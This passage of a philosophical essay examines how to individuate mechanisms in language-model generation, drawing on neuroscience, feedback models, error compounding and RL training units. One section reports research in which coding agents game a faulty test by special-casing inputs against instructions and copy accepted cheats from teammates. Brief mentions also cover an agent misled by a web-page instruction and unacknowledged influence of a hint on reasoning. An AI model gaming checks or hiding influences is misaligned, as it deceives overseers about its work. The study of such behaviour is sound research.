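Here I is the current that an experimenter injects, and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a small leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current reverses. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and change with the voltage. When the voltage rises, m rises almost at once and opens the sodium channels. The other two variables change more slowly. As h falls, the sodium channels shut again, and as n rises, the potassium channels open.

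A brief pulse of current produces one spike. Sodium rushes in and the voltage rises sharply, then the slower variables h and n respond and bring it back down. The cell returns to rest, which Machamer and colleagues list among their privileged endpoints, so a single spike is a mechanism with a clear beginning and end.

A strong enough steady current makes the model neuron fire over and over. Just after a spike, h is still low and n is still high, so the current can't set off another spike until both have partly recovered. These slow variables carry the effect of one spike into the next. After the first few spikes, all four variables (V, m, h and n) repeat the same values in every cycle.

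We can explain the shape of a spike by studying a single spike. But an explanation of why the neuron fires seventy times a second rather than twenty must include the recovery between spikes, which determines when the next one can start. Whether the mechanism is a single spike or the whole repeating process therefore depends on which phenomenon we are explaining.

Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, ties a mechanism's identity to its phenomenon in the same way, and accepts that different phenomena can have overlapping mechanisms. But Bechtel also requires a mechanism to be an enduring structure, so a sequence of causes alone doesn't qualify. In generation, the enduring structure is the network together with its sampler and loop software. By this standard, one mechanism produces every reply the system writes, and a pass or a reply is something that mechanism does.

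### What start-to-finish descriptions leave out

Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, criticizes defining mechanisms as running from set-up to termination conditions. In a living cell, an operation that seems to come late can change one that seems to come early, so a part doesn't always do the same thing in the same way. Biologists like sequential accounts because people find it natural to imagine one event after another.

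One of Bechtel's examples is glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar. Biochemists usually describe it as a sequence of reactions from glucose to alcohol or lactic acid. However, the later reactions produce ATP, a molecule that inhibits an enzyme needed for an earlier reaction. Researchers found that the level of one product of glycolysis in yeast extract rose and fell about once a minute. Someone who thinks only of a sequence from start to finish is likely to dismiss such ups and downs as noise.

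Machamer and colleagues can reply that they never ruled this out, since they say the stages of a mechanism may be "forks, joins, or cycles". Bechtel acknowledges the phrase, but objects that they give no examples and treat a cycle as a minor variant of a sequence. It can be hard to predict how a cycle will behave by going through its stages in one's head. In fruit flies, for example, the protein made from a certain gene blocks further copying of that gene. In 1995, Albert Goldbeter described this feedback with five differential equations and ran them on a computer. The simulated levels rose and fell indefinitely, and returned to the same rhythm after a disturbance. This showed that the proposed mechanism could produce a daily rhythm.

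Bechtel's criticism applies only partly to language models. In glycolysis, many molecules are at different stages at once, so late and early reactions affect each other. The steps of generation happen in strict order, and no step can change an earlier one, so a start-to-finish description of the arithmetic is accurate. But it may not show what the system tends to do over thousands of steps, such as whether errors build up or the text gets stuck. For those questions, Bechtel is right that going through the steps one at a time isn't enough.

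### Drawing a loop or unrolling it

*Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles* (Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson, 2013) addresses the practical problem of representing feedback. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability given its direct causes, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any overall outcome. This fails if the arrows form a loop. If X and Y cause each other, the method gives p(X, Y) = p(X | Y) · p(Y | X), which is true only if X and Y are independent.

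One example from Clarke and colleagues is a head injury. Damage makes the brain swell, swelling raises the pressure inside the skull, pressure cuts the supply of oxygen, and lack of oxygen causes more damage. The damage at the end is later than the damage at the start, so no event causes itself. Clarke and colleagues therefore give each variable a time label and unroll the loop into a line, from damage at time 0 to damage at time 1 and so on. They build the line from a diagram of the starting state and repeated copies of a second diagram, which shows how each moment leads to the next.

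They recommend unrolling the loop to study how things change over time. If a process settles into a balance and only that balance matters, as with the long-term level of thyroid hormone, they keep the loop and calculate the probabilities of the settled state. The choice depends partly on the question, since the same hormone level can drift over a short period and be stable over a long one.

The unrolled version normally assumes that the next state depends only on the present state (the Markov assumption) and that the rule for getting from one state to the next never changes (stationarity). Generation meets the second assumption as long as the weights and sampling settings stay fixed. It meets the first if the state is the whole prefix, but not if the state is only the latest token, because pass 13 depends on 340, which appears several tokens back.

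Unrolling the arithmetic line therefore gives an arrow from every token to every later one. There are 136 arrows among its seventeen tokens, plus those from the question. If each token depended only on the one before, there would be 16 arrows among the seventeen. The chain-rule formula for generation expresses this fully connected diagram as a product of conditional probabilities.

Clarke and colleagues notice that unrolling seems to go against Bechtel's warning about sequences. They answer that the repeated diagram preserves the cyclic organization. They treat the loop as the fundamental model of the mechanism and the unrolled version as a tool for calculation. *A modeling approach for mechanisms featuring causal cycles* (Gebharter and Schurz, 2016) takes a rival method, in which arrows represent mechanisms, and extends it to feedback. Drawing generation as one loop or as a line of eighteen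 steps doesn't change what causes what, so we can't work out how many mechanisms there are from the choice of diagram.

### A hundred steps at 99 percent

We can use errors to test how independent the steps are. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the task. A run of t steps then succeeds with probability pᵗ. If p is 99 percent, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

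Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

H ≈ ln s / ln p

For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps if each step is 99 percent reliable and 693 steps if each is 99.9 percent reliable. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible.

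An experiment then tested whether reliability stays constant. Models were given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote only the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. This decline is better evidence that the turns affect one another than the failure rate over whole conversations. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, but a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would give the same result.

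Accuracy could fall because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length mattered, though much less for larger models. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

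Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from the same tendency that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a history full of wrong answers as a pattern to continue. The independence assumption therefore fails, because past errors change how the next run goes, a bit like the slow variables of a neuron. However, the errors in this test were planted, and a model may react differently to its own mistakes.

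### When the link weakens

By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out a chain of thought before each answer, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers more than likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the reasoning starts afresh each turn. They inspected the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the models' earlier answers.

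Showing a model without thinking mode only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checking introduced errors and used up space in the context window.

Whether the repetitions are independent therefore depends on whether the unit is a token or a turn. Within one turn, the tokens of a chain of thought rely heavily on one another, but the same model can be nearly unaffected by mistakes it made in earlier turns. For the running total, treating each turn as a fresh repetition is a good approximation in thinking mode and a poor one without it.

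Earlier mistakes can still do harm on other kinds of task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models, and performance across eight reasoning tasks dropped by 10 to 20 percent. The new reasoning also tended to contain errors structured like those in the failed attempts, which is hard to explain if the extra text was merely a distraction. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful verification was enough to remove the effect. A worked-out wrong solution may be harder to ignore than a wrong total alone, which could explain why these results look worse than those of the Qwen3 thinking models.

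*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study by Pai and Xian in which models had to track which round they were in over 196 dependent tool calls without writing the number down, and they lost count. In the paper's own tests on Qwen3 models, the counter was written out in the text and stayed correct. Putting information explicitly in the text seems to help a repeated process pass it on.

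A mistake also does not necessarily ruin a run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of an earlier and a later error in runs by AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. The agents recovered from 56.8 percent of the later errors without help. They recovered from 76.0 percent when the earlier error was of the same type and 47.5 percent when it was of a different type. The paper suggests that agents reuse what worked before, so a past mistake can make a later one less harmful. Some types of error may also be easier to recover from, which would raise the same-type figure even if the agents learned nothing.

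Other mistakes last for most of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and found that the original fault typically appeared 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often early faults get fixed. It does show that 37 percent is only a baseline for a hundred steps at 99 percent reliability, because self-conditioning lowers the real figure and recovery raises it.

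### When a text gets stuck

Language models sometimes repeat the same sentence until they reach the length limit. This is the closest thing in generated text to a neuron firing steadily, because in both cases the repetition is what needs explaining.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked inside the network for part of the explanation. From each of four small models, with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within a stretch of 100 tokens. They then compared each artificial neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active. Most of these were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the repetition continued.

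To test whether these neurons had any effect, Hiraoka and Inui set them to zero from the point where each text had started to repeat. This removed the repetition from up to 25 percent of the texts, or 35 percent with the best settings. They conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the problem, and leave the rest unexplained. Boosting the same neurons in texts that hadn't been repetitive caused more repetition than boosting random neurons, though that also caused quite a lot. Typically, the model finished its sentence and then started copying text from before the intervention. So the neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than store a particular phrase.

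These neurons can't be the whole mechanism, because the weights don't change during generation. If a neuron's activity rises from one copy to the next, the growing text must be responsible. Repetition in the prefix activates the neurons, which make another copy more likely. The system then adds that copy, so the prefix contains more repetition. Clarke and colleagues would call this positive feedback, as in the head injury. A single pass over a text that already contains three copies would show the high activity, but not how the copies came about.

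A hypothetical example shows how much the feedback could matter. If the chance of repeating a sentence once more stayed at 50 percent, the chance of ten more copies in a row would be about one in a thousand. If the chance were instead 50 percent for the first extra copy, 80 percent for the second, 95 percent for the third and 99 percent for each of the other seven, the chance of all ten would be about 35 percent. Someone who measured only the chance of the first extra copy would think that long loops were very rare.

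A good explanation of why a model got stuck therefore describes the cycle, including the neurons and the text they respond to, and doesn't need to treat each repetition separately. But Hiraoka and Inui studied small models and generated their texts with greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops. Random sampling gives a model a chance to leave the loop at every token.

### The prefix doesn't go back

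One important difference between generation and a neuron's steady firing is that a language model's prefix gets longer at every step and never returns to what it was. A neuron in steady firing returns in every cycle to the same state, which consists of only four numbers. The citric acid cycle, another of Bechtel's examples, also restores its starting point. Each turn combines new material with a compound left over from the previous turn and ends by producing that compound again.

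The difference affects whether the text must eventually repeat forever. If a model reads only the last thousand tokens and always picks the most probable next one, it must, because the number of possible thousand-token windows is finite and one must eventually come up twice. That number is so large that this guarantee has no practical importance. There is no such guarantee for a model that reads the whole of a growing text, because no prefix ever occurs twice; even in a repetition loop, each copy follows more text than the previous one did.

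Still, the part of the state that matters for a task can recur. The task of combining rearrangements of five objects uses only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, and any two of those 60 combine into another of the 60, so the running result is always one of them, however long the list gets. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the latest total is all the model needs from the past. When a summary of fixed size is enough to determine what should happen next, the run is a case of linked repetition, and the repeated-cycle answer suits it well.

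The arithmetic line is different because its steps do different things and what the system has to carry forward keeps changing. A description of a typical step would cover how the system turns any prefix into a next token, but it would leave out how the system splits up the problem, which is the main thing someone asking about 408 would want to know.

### Are some modes harder to leave than to enter?

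A model that has started apologizing often continues, and one that has refused a request may keep refusing. Like a repetition loop, such a mode can last for many steps even though every prefix is different. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, argues that explaining this requires a separate "trajectory level". On this view, generation is movement through a space of internal states, and some regions of that space are stable and hard to leave. Kelly thinks the concepts used to describe token probabilities, circuits or beliefs don't let us ask whether a mode is harder to leave than to enter.

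To make the question measurable, Kelly proposes an asymmetry coefficient for a mode M:

A(M, γ) = R_out(γ) / R_in(γ)

A probe on the network's internal activity estimates how far the model is in the mode. The experimenter steers the model by adding a vector to that activity. R_in is the size of the smallest vector that brings the model into the mode within a set number of steps, and R_out is the size of the smallest that gets it out. If A is 3, leaving the mode takes a vector three times as large as entering it. The symbol γ stands for the strength of the steering, which is confusing because R_in and R_out are already the minimum strengths needed.

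Kelly compares four explanations of why modes persist, each with its own prediction.

| Why the mode persists | Predicted A | How the model leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text makes similar text more probable | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entering the mode more than leaving it | Above 1, but only for modes such as refusal that training targeted | Smoothly, but with more effort |
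| The model's own output keeps reinforcing the mode | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is a stable region of the internal space | Above 1 for all kinds of modes | Not at first, then suddenly |

Kelly proposes this test but reports no results. Kelly cites related findings, such as models that at first follow a steering vector and then return to their original task while the steering is still on, but accepts that none of these findings shows which of the four explanations is correct.

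The idea itself is not far-fetched. For a certain range of currents, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations allow both steady rest and steady firing, and a well-timed pulse can switch the neuron from one to the other. If generation had similar stable modes, a stretch of text generated in one mode would be a natural unit of explanation, longer than a step and often shorter than a response.

The predictions in the table may not separate the explanations as cleanly as Kelly hopes, though. Under greedy decoding, a gradual change in probabilities doesn't affect the text until a different token becomes the most likely, and the text can then change direction suddenly. So a sudden exit could happen without a stable region. In repetition loops, the model's own output can also make a pattern harder to leave the longer it lasts.

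Kelly puts the most weight on path dependence. If two runs reach the same state by different routes, and one is harder to steer out of the mode than the other, that would favor stable regions over the alternatives. But in an ordinary transformer, two normal runs with identical text also have identical internal states, apart from rounding, so no trace of a different route remains. If their texts differ, that difference could explain the result. An experimenter could get around this by steering one run earlier and waiting until the texts matched, since traces of the steering would remain in the cache. But that would test how long the effects of an intervention last, not whether ordinary generation has stable modes.

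## Is it a loop between an agent and its environment?

The third answer treats the network as an agent and the text as its environment. The network's output changes the text, and the changed text affects its next output, as when a model gets stuck repeating a sentence. Similarly, when a robot moves through a maze, each move changes what its camera picks up, which affects its next move.

The terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook draws the boundary between them closer to the agent than most people would. It counts a robot's motors and an animal's muscles as part of the environment, because anything the agent can't change at will is outside the agent. The chapter also allows actions that are "totally mental or computational",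 which would include the tokens a model writes only to reason. By this rule, nearly everything except the network is environment, so every language model is in a loop with an environment, and how informative that description is depends on what the environment contains.

### What could the environment be?

The sampler is the closest thing to an environment here. Under greedy decoding it adds nothing, because the network's probabilities already determine the token. Random sampling adds a draw that the network can't fully control, much as a robot can't always stop a wheel from slipping. The randomness doesn't depend on what the text is about, so it can disrupt a calculation but can't respond to it.

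The model's own text qualifies as environment under the textbook's rule, because no later pass can change 340 once it is in the prefix. But nothing happens to the text between steps. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on training models from human feedback, points out that this environment is fully deterministic, since the next prefix is just the current prefix with the new token added. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the sampler's random numbers can reproduce a text-only episode (apart from rounding) without consulting anything else. A robot in a maze, by contrast, still has walls to discover. Calling the text an environment in this case therefore adds only the undisputed point that later passes read what earlier steps added.

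Tools are different. Suppose the system writes a request to a calculator, and other software runs the calculation and puts the result into the text. If the calculator is faulty and returns 418, the reply will probably contain 418. The network may explain why the system relied on the calculator, but not why the number was 418. A calculator is predictable, but the result of a web search depends on what other people have published, and a file may contain changes that the system made earlier.

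Users are even more independent, because they have aims and memories that never appear in the text. A user may answer a correct 408 with "Are you sure?" because of something a teacher once told them. Other models can also respond based on things the first model has never seen. They are often copies with the same weights, but each has its own prefix.

The label "environment" is worth using if the model receives input that can't be reproduced from the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling. An explanation of the episode then has to include how that input is produced. Without such input, "environment" is another name for the growing prefix.

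### "Only systems behave"

Some researchers would exclude these outside causes from mechanistic interpretability by definition. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by four conditions. Its explanations must be about the model, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable.

The first condition relies on the distinction between model and system. On their account, a model with greedy decoding is already a system. A model-level explanation explains why the network, considered in isolation, produces the output probabilities it does.

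Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people deal with systems and that "only systems behave". They expect model-level explanations to fall short when a system combines several models or runs elaborate loops around one. A feature inside the network might only point to a process elsewhere in the system. They also accept that someone could explain a whole system causally and mechanistically, and they call the field's focus on the model "historically contingent". In a footnote, they suggest that a new field could develop to explain systems.

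There are good reasons to study the network first. Nobody planned how its weights work together, while a basic sampler is a few lines of readable code. Experiments on a network are also easy to repeat, unlike experiments on a live website or a user. But these reasons don't show that an explanation stops being mechanistic when it mentions a sampler.

The other three conditions don't require the restriction, and one of them counts against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps. The chain from the user's question to 408 goes through seventeen token choices. A strictly model-level explanation has to stop at the probabilities before each choice, so it would have seventeen gaps.

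The restriction would also divide individual studies. Bogdan and colleagues would count as studying the model when they blocked attention to a sentence and measured the change in later token probabilities, but as studying a system when they resampled the same sentence and compared final answers. Yet both experiments were meant to find out what that sentence did.

Most new mechanists choose the phenomenon first and then use the causal facts to determine what belongs to the mechanism. A definition that limits the field to the model fixes the mechanism's boundary before anyone has chosen a phenomenon. This does little harm if the question is why 340 was probable after "17 × 20 =". But if the question is why an agent deleted a file, the main cause may be outside the model, in an instruction on a web page the agent had just opened. Researchers can keep a narrow name for the field without treating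 it as evidence about where the causes are.

### Eighteen actions or one

Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar choice when they train a model, and they have written out both options. Let x be the prompt, y the response with tokens y₁ to y_T, and R(x, y) the response's score.

| | Each token is an action | The whole response is an action |
|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the prefix | x, the prompt |
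| Action | yₜ | y = (y₁, …, y_T) |
| Next state | sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, yₜ) | None, because the episode is over |
| Reward | Usually R(x, y) after the last token | R(x, y) |

*CPGD* (2025) sets out these two formulations, and *From r to Q* (2024) switches between them, using separate notation for each. By the chain rule, both formulations assign the same probability to every response. The first treats the arithmetic line as eighteen successive choices, each from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while the second treats it as one choice from about 10⁹² possible strings of that length.

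Researchers disagree about whether it is better to treat the whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the first approach "does not capture the autoregressive nature of LLMs". *Back to Basics* argues that modelling partial responses is unnecessary because the score is for the finished response and the environment is deterministic. Many programs combine the two approaches. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a common arrangement gives the whole response one score but adds a separate penalty at each token.

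The single-action version works because the model receives no outside input while it is writing. *CPGD* drops the state-transition rule only for a single turn of dialogue. If a calculator returns a result partway through, the system can't choose the remaining tokens until it has that result, so the episode contains at least two actions with an event between them.

### Why Qwen's researchers changed the unit

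The choice of unit can determine whether training works. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that Alibaba's Qwen team used for its Qwen3 models. The method's predecessor, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same question and scores each against the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same credit, so the comma after 340 gets as much as 340 itself.

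A complication arises because writing responses is slow, and engineers therefore use each large batch for several updates. After the first update, the model that is being trained is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. Both methods correct for this with a ratio of new to old probabilities, but GRPO calculates it for each token and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) for the whole response:

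GRPO: wₜ = π_new(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

GSPO: s = (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/T)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the response and π_new is the model after some updates. The exponent 1/T makes s the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a four-token response has ratios of 1.2, 0.85, 1.1 and 0.9. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. GSPO multiplies the ratios to get about 1.01, takes the fourth root, and gives every token a weight of about 1.002.

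Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses the correction. Reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another works when there are many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so its ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up over a long response. They had seen training collapse as a result, and often couldn't recover it even by going back to an earlier version of the model. They conclude that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so the correction should apply to the whole response, as the reward does.

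They compared the methods on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, using tests of mathematics and programming. GSPO trained stably and scored better for the same amount of computation. Both methods discard data whose ratio has moved too far from 1, but GSPO's limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, against 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. If the four-token response had scored above its group's average, GRPO would have kept the whole response and GSPO would have dropped it. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of how noisy the token-level signal is.

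The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only some parts of the network. After one update, about 10 percent of the activated parts differed for the same response, so token ratios fluctuated. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that reused the earlier choice of parts.

Later work makes the lesson less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed GSPO's weights but kept its rule for dropping whole responses. The learning curves mostly overlapped with the originals, so the benefit may come from the dropping rule. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the two units nearly agree when the model has changed little. If each token's ratio is 1 + δₜ and every δₜ is small, then

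∏ₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

For the four-token response, the sum gives 1.05 but the true product is 1.01, a poor match. If every ratio were ten times closer to 1, the sum would give 1.005 and the product would be 1.0046.

Other researchers think the unit is now too large. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that one weight per response hides which tokens deserve credit, and proposes a hybrid. *HISPO* (2026) raises a similar objection for long reasoning, which it divides into segments. Still, *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO to train agents on long tasks, for much the same reason Zheng and colleagues gave. Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant that can give tokens different credit, and suggest using it for multi-turn training.

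### Does a good unit for training make a good unit for explanation?

The argument for GSPO is about where the reward falls and how noisy an estimate is, so the method's success is not evidence that a response is a single thing. We can't tell from either consideration which steps led to 408. Giving the comma and 340 the same weight is reasonable in training when nobody has scored them separately, but it would explain the answer badly.

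An engineer can also switch from GRPO to GSPO without changing how the system generates text. If the two methods happened to produce networks with identical weights, every pass and token choice would be the same in both, given the same random numbers. It would then be strange to say that one network's reply came from a single mechanism and the other's from eighteen.

Training is relevant to function, at least on Garson's view, and rewarding whole responses gives some reason to describe an early step by what it contributes to the answer. But GRPO also rewards whole responses. The two methods differ in how they correct for outdated samples, which has very little to do with function.

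### Pencil, paper and a tuna's wake

Philosophers were already debating where thinking stops before language models could multiply, and one of their standard examples is long multiplication. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) describes someone who multiplies large numbers by writing down partial products. Both sides of the debate agree that the person needs the pencil and paper. Defenders of extended cognition say the written numbers can be parts of the person's thinking, while critics say the thinking happens in the brain and the paper only assists it.

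One way to settle this is to put the boundary at the weak links, as Simon's criterion suggests. Kaplan objects, as Kaiser does, that this lets in background conditions. A toaster depends heavily on its electricity supply, but the generator at the power station isn't part of how it makes toast. Kaplan instead proposes Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which checks for effects in both directions.

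A gecko grips better on some surfaces than on others, but gripping doesn't change the surface, so Kaplan uses the test to class the surface as a background condition. Kaiser, by contrast, counts things in the gecko's surroundings as part of the mechanism. A bluefin tuna swims faster than its muscles alone should allow, partly by using swirls of water that its own tail creates. The swirls and the swimming affect each other, so the swirls pass the test. Ocean currents fail because they affect the tuna but it can't change them.

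Kaplan also considers a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a memory disorder who relies on a notebook to find his way around. A wrong address in the notebook would send Otto to the wrong street, and Otto rewrites the notebook as he uses it. Kaplan provisionally concludes that the notebook passes the test, but would prefer a real experiment.

By this test, a model's own text is like the tuna's wake, because the model adds to the text and the text affects what it writes next. A notes file that an agent keeps editing is similar. The user's original question and a read-only reference document are more like an ocean current, because they affect the model but it doesn't change them. However, a user in a long conversation also seems to pass the test, since the user and the model each affect what the other writes. If passing is enough, the user is part of the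 model's thinking. Gillett et al. (2022) discuss this worry as "cognitive bloat", in which a cognitive system swells to include everything that affects it.

### When too much counts as a part

In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel traces some of the trouble to Kaplan's leaving out Craver's first condition, that a component must be part of the whole. Two things can affect each other without either being part of the other, as when being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired. The same could be said of the user and the model if the behavior in question is only the model's writing. If it is the whole conversation, the user is, unsurprisingly, part of it.

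Critics object that requiring parthood assumes what is in dispute. Krickel answers that parthood is only a necessary condition. A mouse's stomach is inside the mouse as it navigates a maze, but that doesn't make digestion part of how it navigates. In *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, Michael Kirchhoff argues instead that when two things continuously affect each other, the causal loop can itself make an outside factor part of cognition. On that view, a lively conversation might be one system.

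Even with the condition restored, the test counts too many things as part of the mechanism, as Krickel shows with an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues. People copied a pattern of colored blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorizing it, and they took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes on the center. Kaplan treats the eye movements as part of the mechanism for the task. But the arm movements pass the test too, since changing the pattern changes how the arms move, and holding the arms still disrupts the copying. Hardly anyone thinks this shows that memory extends into the arms. Krickel calls this problem the "Challenge of Trivial Extendedness".

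Krickel's solution is to separate the behavior in an experiment from the capacity that researchers want to study. Copying blocks by hand is only one way to test working memory. If people instead say where each block should go, their arms are no longer components. On this proposal, a part counts as *cognitive* only if it is a component however researchers set up the inputs and outputs for that capacity. Showing that a part qualifies therefore takes many experiments, and a single exception rules it out. Krickel's most promising candidate outside the brain is gesturing during spatial problem-solving, but the evidence for it is incomplete.

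The proposal applies quite well to language models. Suppose the capacity is multiplying two-digit numbers. If a model can also give the answer, 408, at once, the written partial products are like the arms, needed for showing the work but not for multiplying. Combining a very long list of rearrangements may be different. If the theorists are right about what fixed-depth circuits can't do, an ordinary transformer needs to write down intermediate results however someone sets up the task. A model that reasons in vectors could avoid writing them, but Krickel allows the answer to differ between types of system.

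To explain a reply, though, we sometimes need a broader class of parts than the cognitive ones. Krickel agrees that the arms are components of the mechanism for copying blocks by hand. Similarly, a calculator can be a component of the mechanism that led to 408 even if nobody would call it part of the model's mind.

### A cheat that spreads through a shared record

An agent's behavior can depend heavily on what responds to it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of agents that cheat on programming tasks. Each problem came with a faulty test that expected the wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were told not to write code that treated test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong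 answer for that one input.

Agents in teams could open a shared file containing their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The study had 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. Most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, while 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

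In those live teams, the agents who saw a cheat might have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Another experiment avoids this problem by planting the cheats and varying only their number.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Both the label and the code affected whether agents copied a cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, and that the code also supplies a way to get past the test. The second suggestion would explain why agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

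Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

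The weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout these comparisons, so neither explains why one gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated and another didn't. The difference came from other agents' code and the labels on it. Once an agent has opened the shared file, the file's contents are in the agent's prefix, and someone could explain the agent's next token from that prefix. But to explain why cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent across a network, they would have to follow the code from one agent to the next, because no single agent's episode contains that change.

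The network's weights still matter. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the same kind of record had no such effect on it. Vaid also used a probe to measure how strongly Llama-3.1-8B represented cheating as permitted, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence for the permission account than the experiments with labels.

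A follow-up test gave agents a new problem and an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so little of the tendency to cheat was passed on through the notes.

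Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. We therefore can't tell from the results how often such a cheat would start or spread in ordinary work.

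## What does an explanation miss if it stops at one pass, or never looks inside one?

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model reasons for a page without mentioning the professor, then answers B, which is wrong. Someone who examines only the last pass will find that B was probable because the reasoning favors it, but won't learn why the reasoning favors B. Someone who examines only the reasoning text can't tell whether the professor's opinion influenced it, because the text never mentions the professor.

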